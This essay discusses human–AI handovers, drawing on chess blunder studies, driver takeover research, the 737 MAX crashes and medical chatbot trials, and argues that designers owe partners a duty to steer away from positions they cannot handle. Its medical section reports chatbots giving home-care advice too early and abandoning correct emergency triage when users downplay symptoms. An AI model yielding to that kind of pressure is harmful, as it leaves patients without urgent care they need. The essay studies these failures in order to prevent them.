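| The car predicted that this driver would probably fail at this bend | A forecast from before the handover, by a predictor whose earlier forecasts of, say, 60% came true about 60% of the time |
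| The maker knew that drivers like this one often fail at such bends | A failure rate among representative drivers in similar conditions |
| Nobody predicted the failure, but a reasonable maker would have | Research, incident reports or affordable tests that were available at the time |
| Nobody could have expected it: the driver fainted for the first time in their life | Grounds for thinking that a reasonable search would have found nothing |

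A driver's failure counts as foreseen if the car predicts it for that driver, or if the maker knows how often similar drivers fail. A maker who knows only the rate can set a rule for everybody, such as no handovers within fifteen seconds of a bend. If the car can predict failure for each driver, it can hand over to one and keep driving for another.

It is hard to judge afterwards whether a reasonable maker would have predicted a failure. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, showed that people who know how an episode ended overrate how likely that ending was beforehand. Evidence from before the failure therefore counts for much more than an expert's later feeling that anyone could have predicted it.

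### Chess blunders: the player or the position

Chess is a good way to test how well we can predict individual mistakes. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared three predictors of a blunder: the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. They used positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these and stored the results in a "tablebase", so the study didn't have to rely on a chess engine's estimates. A move is a blunder if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

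Their main measure of difficulty is simple. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its "blunder potential" is β = b/n, the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than random. Anderson and colleagues found that the blunder rate roughly follows the formula

γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c says how many times likelier the player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate blunder rates:

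| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Skill matters a great deal within each row, but the position matters more than most people would guess. Among the amateurs, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than adding 600 rating points lowered it, even though a player with a 600-point advantage wins almost every game. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with most of a minute left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8.

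The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify blunders, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 55% of the time with only the players' ratings and 53% with only the time left. With measures of the position's difficulty, it was right 75% of the time, and adding ratings and time did not improve this. With blunder potential alone, it was right 73% of the time.

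This is encouraging for a system meant to avoid dangerous positions, because the position is the part of the problem it can influence. A crude count of the ways to go wrong may identify many of these positions before the system has any information about its partner. A model of the individual is still useful, however. When Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, using 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. A system choosing between two equally dangerous positions would have to rely on information about the person, which may be why the chess engines in the later team experiments gained so much from a model of the particular player.

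Other results suggest that relying on a partner's general competence is risky. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Players also blundered more on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position. So a partner who hesitates after a handover may be finding the position too hard rather than taking sensible care.

Human intuition is also not a very high standard of foresight here. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 visitors from chess forums pairs of positions and asked them which of the two White had blundered in. The visitors were right 69% of the time, and the classifier 79%, so a machine can foresee some failures that an experienced human colleague would miss. But the classifier relied on a tablebase to count the possible blunders, and no tablebase exists for a wet road or a hospital ward. It also only had to predict single moves, mostly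 from games in which each player had three minutes in total.

### What a warning is worth when failures are rare

An accuracy of 75% on a half-and-half sample says little about how a predictor will do in use, because most moves are not blunders and most handovers go well. Suppose that a system predicts failed handovers. It catches 80% of the failures that are coming and wrongly flags 10% of the handovers that would have gone well. If 5% of handovers fail, 1,000 handovers turn out like this:

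| | Partner would fail | Partner would cope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system is right in 40 of its 135 warnings:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

So the partner would have coped in seven out of ten flagged handovers. About 7% of the same predictor's warnings would be right if only 1% of handovers failed, and 67% would be right if 20% failed. A maker cannot tell how far to trust the warnings without knowing how often partners fail.

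The predictor is still informative. A flagged partner has a 30% chance of failing, compared with 5% for partners overall and about 1.2% for those not flagged. When a partner is flagged, the system has foreseen a risk six times the usual one, though not that this partner will fail. Whether it should act on that risk depends on what would be lost by acting.

Suppose steering away adds a ten-minute detour and a failed handover wastes an hour. If the detour always prevents the failure, it saves an average of 0.30 × 60, or about 18 minutes, on a flagged handover, so it is worth taking. On an unflagged one it would save less than a minute. If the detour prevented only half of the failures on flagged handovers, it would save nine minutes but take ten, so the system should carry on as planned. An earlier alert or a short briefing takes much less time than a detour, so it can be worthwhile even when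 most flags are wrong. A predictor should therefore report a probability instead of a yes or no, since a 30% chance of failure may justify a briefing but not a detour.

Acting on these warnings also prevents the system's maker from collecting the evidence that would correct them. If the system avoids all 135 flagged handovers, no one finds out that 95 of them would have gone well. The records will contain ten failures in 865 handovers, and the maker may be pleased with the predictor without knowing how often its warnings were false. The maker can recover some of this information by letting a random share of flagged handovers go ahead where a failure would do little harm, or by running them in a simulator.

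### Drivers who take the wheel back

An example can assume a 5% failure rate, but the real rate for people is hard to establish. Much of the best evidence comes from driving, though the reasons to expect trouble predate self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined control rooms and cockpits where machines did the routine work and people stood by for emergencies. She argued that operators lose skill when they rarely control a process by hand, and that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they step in, because something has usually gone wrong. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault until it no longer can, so the person takes over when the fault is at its worst.

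This last point matters for the choice of positions because the controller's success at keeping things normal makes its continuation value look good, while the takeover value falls behind unnoticed.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automated cars. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at some other task. They were faster in urgent situations, with an audible or vibrating alert, and after practising one takeover in the experiment.

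Averages like these can mislead a designer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 770 metres in 25.7. A system that plans for the average driver will hand over far too late for some drivers, though part of the spread may reflect people taking their time because nothing was urgent.

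Drivers can also drive poorly after they have their hands back on the wheel. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer stably within the lane. *"Take Over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings five and seven seconds before an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally drove worse, so a fast takeover can be a sign of a bad position.

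A car might be able to tell which drivers will fail by monitoring them. Wiehr and colleagues point to existing measures of vigilance that use heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance, and they wanted their car to model both the user's momentary states and slowly changing traits such as experience. Their planner forecasts which situations the car cannot handle, and therefore when a handover will be necessary. The car would need a separate forecast of whether the driver will manage the handover.

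A test-track experiment gives reason for caution about such monitoring. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system for about half an hour before an obstacle appeared that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one of them hit it even though they were looking at it. Some had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it. A camera that checks whether drivers are looking at the road would have classified many of these people as ready.

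The same experiment also supports the opposite reading, since 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. A manufacturer with these results knows that a sizeable minority of drivers will fail in this position, but not which ones. That is enough to support a general rule about when to hand over control, but it is weak evidence for treating any particular driver as about to crash.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

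Pilots have far more training than drivers, and Boeing relied on that training when it assessed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS program pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and it used readings from only one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional automation that did not learn, but it is a clear example of a system putting its human partners in a position they could not handle.

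Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise that the stabiliser was moving, pull back on the control column, correct the stabiliser with the switches on the column and, if it kept moving, cut off its electric power. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own, without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. On the accident flights, that fault also triggered the control column's stall-warning shaker and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the cause among several alarms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

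Boeing's tests left out the alarms that the pilots had to deal with, so Boeing had in effect estimated how well pilots could take over in a different situation. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for all the alerts a failure can set off and for their effect on the pilots.

There is also evidence that the position was not hopeless. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. That crew, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser and flew on to their destination. The flight shows that trained pilots can sometimes do what Boeing expected, but the takeover value could still be far too low for an airliner.

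Whether a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen the failure is easier to judge than whether anyone at Boeing did. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". One slow response doesn't establish a failure rate, but it was a reason to run the test with the full set of alarms and ordinary airline pilots, which Boeing could have afforded. After the first crash, Boeing also had a real case to examine, so it had much stronger evidence before the second.

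### Lay users with a medical chatbot

After a conversation with a medical chatbot, the person must decide what to do with its suggestions about what might be wrong, such as whether to call an ambulance or go to bed. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this handover from chatbot to person in a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Three models first worked through the scenarios alone. Then 1,298 people in Britain worked from such scenarios, each using either one of the models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The figures come from Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

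| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. The lower row is closer to what matters for a patient than the more striking drop from 94.9%, and in that row the models on their own were right only a little more than half the time. Even a user who told the chatbot everything and followed its advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care.

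The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists several causes. Users did not know what information the model needed. The model's answers varied a lot with small changes in wording, and they often mixed good advice with bad, which users could not tell apart. In one pair of conversations that Reuters describes, both users had the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The model told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told the one who called it "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. It would be odd to count this as a failure by the second user. Part of what looks like a partner's failure may be the system's sensitivity to how people talk.

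The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024 and several generations behind the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. But *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by one of the trial's researchers, says triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Newer tests partly support this, though they measure different things.

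Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, gave three models from July 2026 four scripted conversations that opened as a patient might, with a vague complaint and a harmless explanation. One patient had been vomiting and suspected food poisoning. It came out only later that the patient had diabetes, had skipped insulin and was breathing strangely, which can mean a life-threatening emergency. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, so a patient who stopped reading there might simply rest at home.

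The researchers then added a short general instruction to ask first, correct unsafe plans and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician. Cases of early home-care advice fell from 9 to none, and summaries rose from none to 10. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The test was small and used scripted or simulated patients, so it shows how the models behave towards a vague patient but doesn't show what a real patient would do next.

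People can also talk a chatbot out of correct advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation, in several languages, with triage chatbots that ran on ChatGPT, Claude and a medical model called MedGemma. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but backed down when the user played the symptoms down. In a version for Kenya, the advice initially held up in two of nine scenarios. It held up in all nine after the developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a related test with 60 written cases. According to Hua and colleagues, the system under-rated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendation was also much more likely to change when the text mentioned family or friends who thought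 the problem was minor.

The largest newer experiment with real people suggests that one remedy is for the chatbot to interview the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis. Clinicians checked the chatbots' suggestions for 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and whether they asked standard medical questions or chose their own made no significant difference.

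If users fail partly because they do not know what to tell the system, a system that asks them questions can help without steering to a different position. But Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses. They did not measure whether people understood the list or went to the right place afterwards, the step at which the Oxford participants did no better than the control group. The study's model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old now. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a trial that comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison. It lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

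### Programmers who inherit AI-assisted code

Some failures that people expect don't appear when tested. Many programmers have worried that code written with an AI assistant will be hard for the next developer to work on, because its first author may never have fully understood it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

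In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers received the resulting code at random and had to extend it without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of code in how long the new developers took or in the quality of what they produced. The assistants saved time in the first phase, with a median reduction of 30.7%.

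If a company had treated the expected failure as foreseen and told its developers to avoid AI assistance for the sake of their successors, it would have lost nearly a third of its speed on such tasks to avoid a problem that the experiment could not detect. A widely shared expectation is a reason to run a test, and before this one, the main reason to believe that successors would often fail was that it seemed plausible.

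A null result in a trial of this size does not rule out a small effect. It also covers only successors who inherited a finished feature in a modest application, built under a human developer's supervision. A developer who takes over a large program that an agent left two thirds finished is in a very different position, and may have nobody to ask about it.

### Testing with the people who will take over

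A test of the system alone can estimate its continuation value but not its takeover value, which depends on a person who is absent from the test. The Oxford trial shows how far apart the two values can be, and *Echoes of AI* shows that a gap many people take for granted may not exist. The makers could not have worked out either result from the system's own score.

A trial with a control group also shows how people would have done without the system. If the Oxford researchers had tested only chatbot users, a reader might have blamed the 44.2% on the difficulty of medicine for lay people. The control group showed that the chatbot had not measurably improved people's results, even though it could answer most of the questions correctly.

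Simulated users are cheaper, and *SIM-UT* used them to find a serious fault that the developers could then repair. But they are much better at revealing a failure than at ruling one out, because a simulated patient can be vague or play down a symptom only in ways that someone programmed or that a language model happens to produce. According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues concluded that human users bring problems that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict.

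When observing real users, though, the maker has to measure what they did after using the system and whether it was right. *SIM-UT* warns that satisfaction scores would reward the fault it found, since a user who has just played down a symptom will be glad to hear that it is nothing serious. A maker who counts only complaints and ratings could have millions of users and still not know how often they fail.

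Even a good trial can miss rare failures. If none of n handovers fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A trial of 1,300 people with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.23%, or 2,300 failures in a million handovers, which no airline could accept.

For dangers like these, waiting for the bad position to arise naturally takes too long. Testers have to create it on purpose, with ordinary users instead of test pilots and with all the alarms and distractions that would occur in service. A simulator lets them do this without risking anyone's life. They can also use it to measure how often people in that position succeed, which is the figure a system needs for planning.

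## The argument for a duty to steer away

A maker can measure exactly how often partners fail in a position and still not have shown that its system ought to avoid it. The case for such a duty is easiest to see with two people. A mountain guide who has felt feverish since breakfast is taking a novice to a hut. One way there follows an exposed ridge, and the other is a valley path that takes two hours longer. The guide can lead the novice safely by either. If the guide collapses halfway, though, a novice on the path can walk on alone, while a novice on the ridge will probably fall or get stuck. The guide ought to take the path, and the reasons seem to carry over to an AI system:

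1. The system can foresee that its partner will probably fail in a certain position.
2. The system's own earlier choice decides whether the partner ends up there.
3. Another course is open at acceptable cost.
4. Whoever takes on the role of helper owes the person helped care against foreseeable harm that the helper's own choices bring about.

So the system ought to steer away from the position.

Only premise 4 is openly moral, but the words "probably" and "acceptable" bring judgement into the others too.

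### How likely the failure has to be

"Probably" is too strong a condition when the stakes are high. A novice with a 10% chance of falling will probably get off the ridge, but that is still a terrible risk to leave someone with to save two hours. It can also be reasonable to enter a position that is very bad for the partner when a handover there is very unlikely.

Suppose that a novice left alone has a serious accident 60% of the time on the ridge and 2% of the time on the path. Choosing the ridge then adds a risk of 0.58 times the guide's chance of collapsing. The added risk is 2.9%, or about 1 in 34, if the guide is feverish and has a 5% chance of collapsing, and about 1 in 3,400 if the guide is healthy and has a 1 in 2,000 chance. A guide who refused risks as small as the second could hardly take novices into the mountains. Premise 1 should therefore refer to the chance that a handover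 happens and the partner then fails, weighted by how bad the failure would be. This version of the premise takes the partner's likely mistakes as given, as actualists do, whereas possibilists would count the best the partner could do.

In the premise, "can" has to cover what a system could foresee if its maker had taken reasonable care in building it. A system without a model of its human partner cannot foresee that partner's failures, and if that were an excuse, a maker could escape the duty by leaving the model out.

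Foresight also has to come early enough to be useful. In January 2025 a man and his girlfriend were climbing the Grossglockner, Austria's highest mountain. About 50 metres below the summit, she became too exhausted to go on. He left her after midnight to find help, and she froze to death. In February 2026 an Innsbruck court convicted him of manslaughter through gross negligence. Hairsine and Burke (2026), in *Austria convicts climber over girlfriend's death on mountain*, report that the judge, himself an experienced mountaineer, thought the man should have realised well before they got into difficulty that she could not complete the climb.

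### Doing, enabling or allowing harm

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If a system that leads its partner into a bad position only allows the resulting harm, a fairly small drawback to steering away might excuse it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot distinguished four ways a person can be connected to a harmful sequence of events: starting it, keeping it going, removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and failing to stop it. She counted the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it.

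Judged from the handover onward, the system has only stopped helping. Jeff McMahan's account would support that reading. He holds that people who withdraw protection merely allow harm if they provided the protection themselves and it depended on their continuing effort. A guide's help on a ridge is this kind of protection, so a guide who collapses has not harmed anyone by collapsing.

But the argument is about the guide's choice to take the novice onto the ridge. Frances Kamm thinks that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because a person who is left to die loses only what they would have had through the other person's help. The novice loses more than that, because without the guide they would never have been on the ridge. A patient who was ill before opening a medical chatbot loses only the chatbot's help if it is useless, unless the conversation took the place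 of a call to a doctor.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a third category. A person enables harm if their action is relevant to it but no complete causal process connects the action to the harm. Leading a partner into a position where the partner later makes a mistake fits this description fairly well, since the harm still depends on the handover and the mistake.

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether other people recognise the category. In one experiment, 240 people in the United States each read a short story about a cart that rolls downhill and injures a man called Tom. In one version, another man, John, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape. In another, John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. The readers had to call it doing, allowing or enabling harm. These are the shares who chose enabling:

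| What John does | He knows Tom will be hurt and could easily refrain | He could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks Tom's escape | 53% | 77% |
| Removes the rock | 37% | 63% |

Enabling was the most common answer in all four versions, but each version had only 30 readers, and where enabling was least common it led by one vote. The labels also depended on blame. When John simply pushed the cart but could not have known that Tom was below, 53% still called it enabling. If people choose the word "did" partly because they already blame someone, it would be circular to argue that a system's maker is to blame because the system "did" the harm.

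In a further experiment, on compensation, people judged enabling harm to be more like doing it when John was culpable, and more like allowing it when he was innocent. "Culpable" meant that he knew what would happen and could have refrained with little sacrifice. Premises 1 and 3 require something close to this. So where those premises hold, it may make little practical difference whether leading a partner into a bad position is doing harm or enabling it. However, the experiments concerned carts and rocks, and what someone owes after an injury is not quite the same as what they owed before it.

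The category still affects how much the duty can demand. Barry and Øverland argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. Reliance also makes the duty more demanding. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) defends the view that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, using cases where people act on a reasonable belief that some protection will stay in place. A driver who looks away because the car has handled every bend for months may be acting on such a belief. The belief would be less reasonable if the car often handed over control at bends.

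The word "decides" in premise 2 is too strong. In tag-team chess the partner plays about half the team's moves, so the engine can only change the odds of reaching a position. That is enough to make it responsible for its share, just as someone who poisons a meal can kill without being certain the dose will work. But nearly every choice raises someone's risk of harm, and Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that a strict rule against doing harm would therefore leave us paralysed. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if the behaviour raises someone's risk as judged beforehand. With that restriction, premise 2 covers a car that picks the road with the worse handovers, but not an autopilot that has only difficult positions to choose from after both engines fail.

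A system that has already made the bad choice may still owe its human partner more than a stranger would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Jason Hanna thinks she must give the warning even if she could save five people from drowning instead, but she may not run over an innocent person to get there in time. By the same reasoning, a guide who feels the first symptoms on the ridge has a stronger duty to call for help than a passing climber, but that duty also has limits.

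### What counts as an acceptable cost

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. By this rough legal formula, leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. For the feverish guide, B is two hours of walking and P × L is a 2.9% chance of a death or serious injury, so the path is an easy choice.

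For an AI system, the burden also has to include the results it gives up when it takes an easier course and no handover comes. Suppose a surgical robot must choose between a newer technique and an older one that the surgeon could finish more easily, and the chances of success are the same as for the two routes in the first section. If the robot hands over in one operation in twenty, the newer technique succeeds 95.1% of the time overall and the older one 92.6%. The surgeon would probably fail after a handover with the newer technique, and the robot's choice would be to blame for the position. But patients would be worse off overall if the robot steered away.

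The duty can only be one consideration among others. The partner's likely failure and the harm it would do to people count in favour of the easier course. Lost time, worse results and any danger that course poses to others count against it. Averaging over outcomes also ignores whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk. It would be unfair for a car to save its passenger ten minutes by risking a bad handover beside a school, even if the expected benefit slightly outweighed the expected harm.

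A human helper can also object that helping would put them in danger, which a machine mostly cannot do. A guide need not protect a novice by taking a route that puts the guide in mortal danger. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, explains this permission by saying that people's bodies belong to them, and would not really be theirs if others could demand their use whenever it did more good. A driverless car does not own its body in that sense. Woollard doubts that requiring a design that minimises traffic deaths wherever possible asks too much of programmers or owners if the car is empty, the law is clear and the engineering is not too hard.

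The case is different when a car carries passengers. Woollard points out that they do nothing themselves when the car moves into danger to protect someone else, but they still need protection against being carried into it. So "acceptable cost" in premise 3 should include losses to people, including owners and passengers, and count the machine's survival only for its value to them. This makes the duty more demanding for a machine than for a guide.

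### Why a helper owes care

Any of four facts might explain why the guide owes the novice care: the guide accepted the role, the novice depends on the guide, the guide knows more, and the guide can prevent the accident more easily than anyone else. These facts do not always occur together.

A professional guide takes on the role by agreement, but the man on the Grossglockner was an amateur climbing with his girlfriend. The Independent's *Austrian court convicts man whose girlfriend died* (2026) reports that he told the court he had no formal Alpine training, that her knowledge was not far short of his and that they had made all their decisions together. The judge put her mountaineering knowledge "galaxies" below his and held that he had failed in his "leadership responsibility". According to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), the judge called him "undoubtedly" a guide on that climb. The court based the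 role on the difference in skill and her reliance on him, though there was no contract. A car maker whose manual calls its system "only an assistant" might find the role just as hard to disclaim.

The verdict is weaker support for a duty to steer away specifically, because prosecutors also accused the man of failing to wrap her in the bivouac bag or emergency blanket she carried, and of not making clear to the mountain police that the couple needed rescuing. He has appealed, and Heute's *Tod am Großglockner* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the hearing date.

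Dependence may create a duty even without an accepted role. In his 1985 book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that we have responsibilities to everyone who is vulnerable to our actions and choices, not only to people to whom we have made promises or signed contracts. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, the more someone depends on your choices, the greater your responsibility to protect their interests. On this view, premise 2 already establishes most of premise 4, because if the system's choice of route determines how hard the partner's task will be, the partner is vulnerable to that choice in the way that creates a duty.

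The same commentator accepts part of this in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*. Duties towards animals cannot rest on anybody's agreement, so agreement is not the only source of special duties, but many special duties still have a voluntary element. That seems right for the guide. A mistake would be so serious because the novice depends on the guide, but the duty to spend the day preventing one falls on this guide, and not some other climber on the mountain, because the guide agreed to lead.

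Superior knowledge alone is a weaker basis for the duty. A spectator with a chess engine on a phone may know that a player is about to lose, but owes the player nothing. Knowledge matters when the party that has it also has control and the partner lacks that knowledge, because the partner then cannot guard against the danger.

Another sort of reason for giving someone a duty is that they can prevent the harm most easily. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued that the law should often place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider". A car maker can often qualify, since it can change the route planner once for a million cars, whereas each driver would have to stay alert on every trip. But sometimes it is easier for the driver to put down a phone, or for the road authority to repaint a line. Being able to prevent harm most easily is a good reason for a legislator to assign someone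 a duty, but it does little to explain why the novice in particular has a claim on the guide.

The premise does not hold in some cases, such as a friendly game of chess, where the partner loses only the game and so faces hardly any harm. The engine should often avoid the rook sacrifice anyway, because the duller move wins more games with a weak partner, as Hamade and colleagues found with their adapted engines. That reason concerns only good play, so if the sacrifice won more games despite the partner's weakness, the engine would wrong nobody by playing it.

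A person may also be in danger before they turn to a system. Suppose a hiker lost in fog opens a route-finding app. The app is not responsible for the hiker's being there, but it is responsible for every instruction it then gives. If it sends the hiker down a gully that needs a rope, premise 2 applies to that choice. Until then, the hiker has a claim to the app's help, which most philosophers in this debate would treat as weaker than a claim not to be led into danger.

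Premise 4 is too narrow when the partner's mistake endangers someone else. A pedestrian on a bend has accepted no help from the car and gets nothing from its faster route. Woollard argues that people in the road should keep their protection against harm even when the car has no human driver. On that view, the pedestrian's claim does not depend on anyone's role as a helper, and it may well be stronger than the driver's. The premise should therefore cover care for anyone the partner's failure would foreseeably hurt.

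Finally, the partner may have knowingly chosen the harder course. If the novice hears that the guide is feverish, understands what being alone on the ridge would mean and still wants to go, the guide has a weaker duty to insist on the path, and insisting may be paternalistic. But the choice has to be informed, and a driver who taps "fastest route" has agreed to save time, probably without knowing how likely a difficult handover is. Even an informed driver cannot waive the pedestrian's claim.

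### Whether an AI system can owe anything

On one view, an AI system is the wrong kind of thing to have duties. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that holds commitments as its own and acts on reasons. A language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and drawing one at random is not the same as choosing it. Current law also assigns no duties to AI systems and treats them as property, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. The survey in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found that they count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

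*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) presents a more generous view, in which an AI system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. A chess program that picks the highest-scoring move does not qualify, because a mechanical description explains its behaviour just as well, but a more complex system might. To bear moral responsibility, it would also need a capacity for moral judgement, which engineers might one day build. Similarly, we already explain a company's behaviour as the choices of an agent, even though no single person makes them.

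*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) observes that both sides assume the answer depends on the system's properties. Woollard suggests that the answer may partly be for us to decide. We already count a driver who freezes at the wheel as doing what the car does, although the driver has not moved. We could agree to treat a driverless car as an agent, or to treat its owner or maker as doing what it does. The existing convention for drivers is not good enough for handovers, because it would count the driver as having hit a pedestrian even if the car had chosen an impossible position two seconds earlier.

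The law could also create duties for AI systems without settling the philosophical questions. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes that AI agents should have real legal duties but need not have rights. The alternative is a legal fiction in which an AI "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe objects that AI systems will increasingly do things no human could do, and that the fiction cannot handle laws written only for AI. A duty to steer away could easily face the first problem, because a human helper rarely has a calibrated forecast of a partner's mistakes twenty moves ahead.

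Someone would still have to build a system that complies with a legal duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the problem that the behaviour of trained networks does not reduce to fixed rules, so developers cannot simply write the law into them.

The argument can proceed without settling whether an AI system is a moral agent. Woollard notes that, unless driverless cars are moral agents, a demand on a car is strictly a demand on how people design it. On this reading, those who design and deploy a system ought to build and use one that steers away from positions its partner cannot handle. This does not give designers a new kind of task, because they must already determine how the system chooses between routes, and leaving the partner out of the calculation is also a design decision. They need not have foreseen a particular bend, but they owe the partner a system that steers away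 when it forecasts that the partner could not handle what is ahead.

Deployers share the duty because they know things the maker does not. A hospital that gives the surgical robot to surgeons who have never practised the newer technique lowers the takeover value of every operation that uses that technique. The maker could reasonably have assumed that the surgeons had practised it. If an AI system one day qualifies as a moral agent, it may also owe the partner something, but that would not excuse its maker for a careless design.

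### When a smaller measure is enough

Even if all the premises hold, they establish only that somebody owes the partner care. Steering away is one form of care, but usually an inefficient one, because the system has to do it on every run, whether or not a handover comes. A ten-minute detour adds ten minutes to every trip. If the car could instead stop safely and lose an hour on one trip in fifty, the average delay would be 1.2 minutes per trip.

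The sensible rule is to use the cheapest measure that raises the partner's chance of success to an acceptable level, or makes the handover unnecessary. The usual order of cost, from lowest to highest, is as follows:

| Measure | Main cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A little of the partner's attention | The partner has the skill and the time, and would fail only through being unprepared |
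| Briefing | Time before or during the handover | The partner has the skill but does not know the state of the task |
| Earlier handover | The system's better work on the stretch in between | The partner can manage the hard part if already in control when it begins |
| Safe stopping | A delay when nobody can take over | Waiting does little harm and there is somewhere safe to wait |
| Steering away | A slower or worse course on every run | An easier course exists, and its cost is acceptable |

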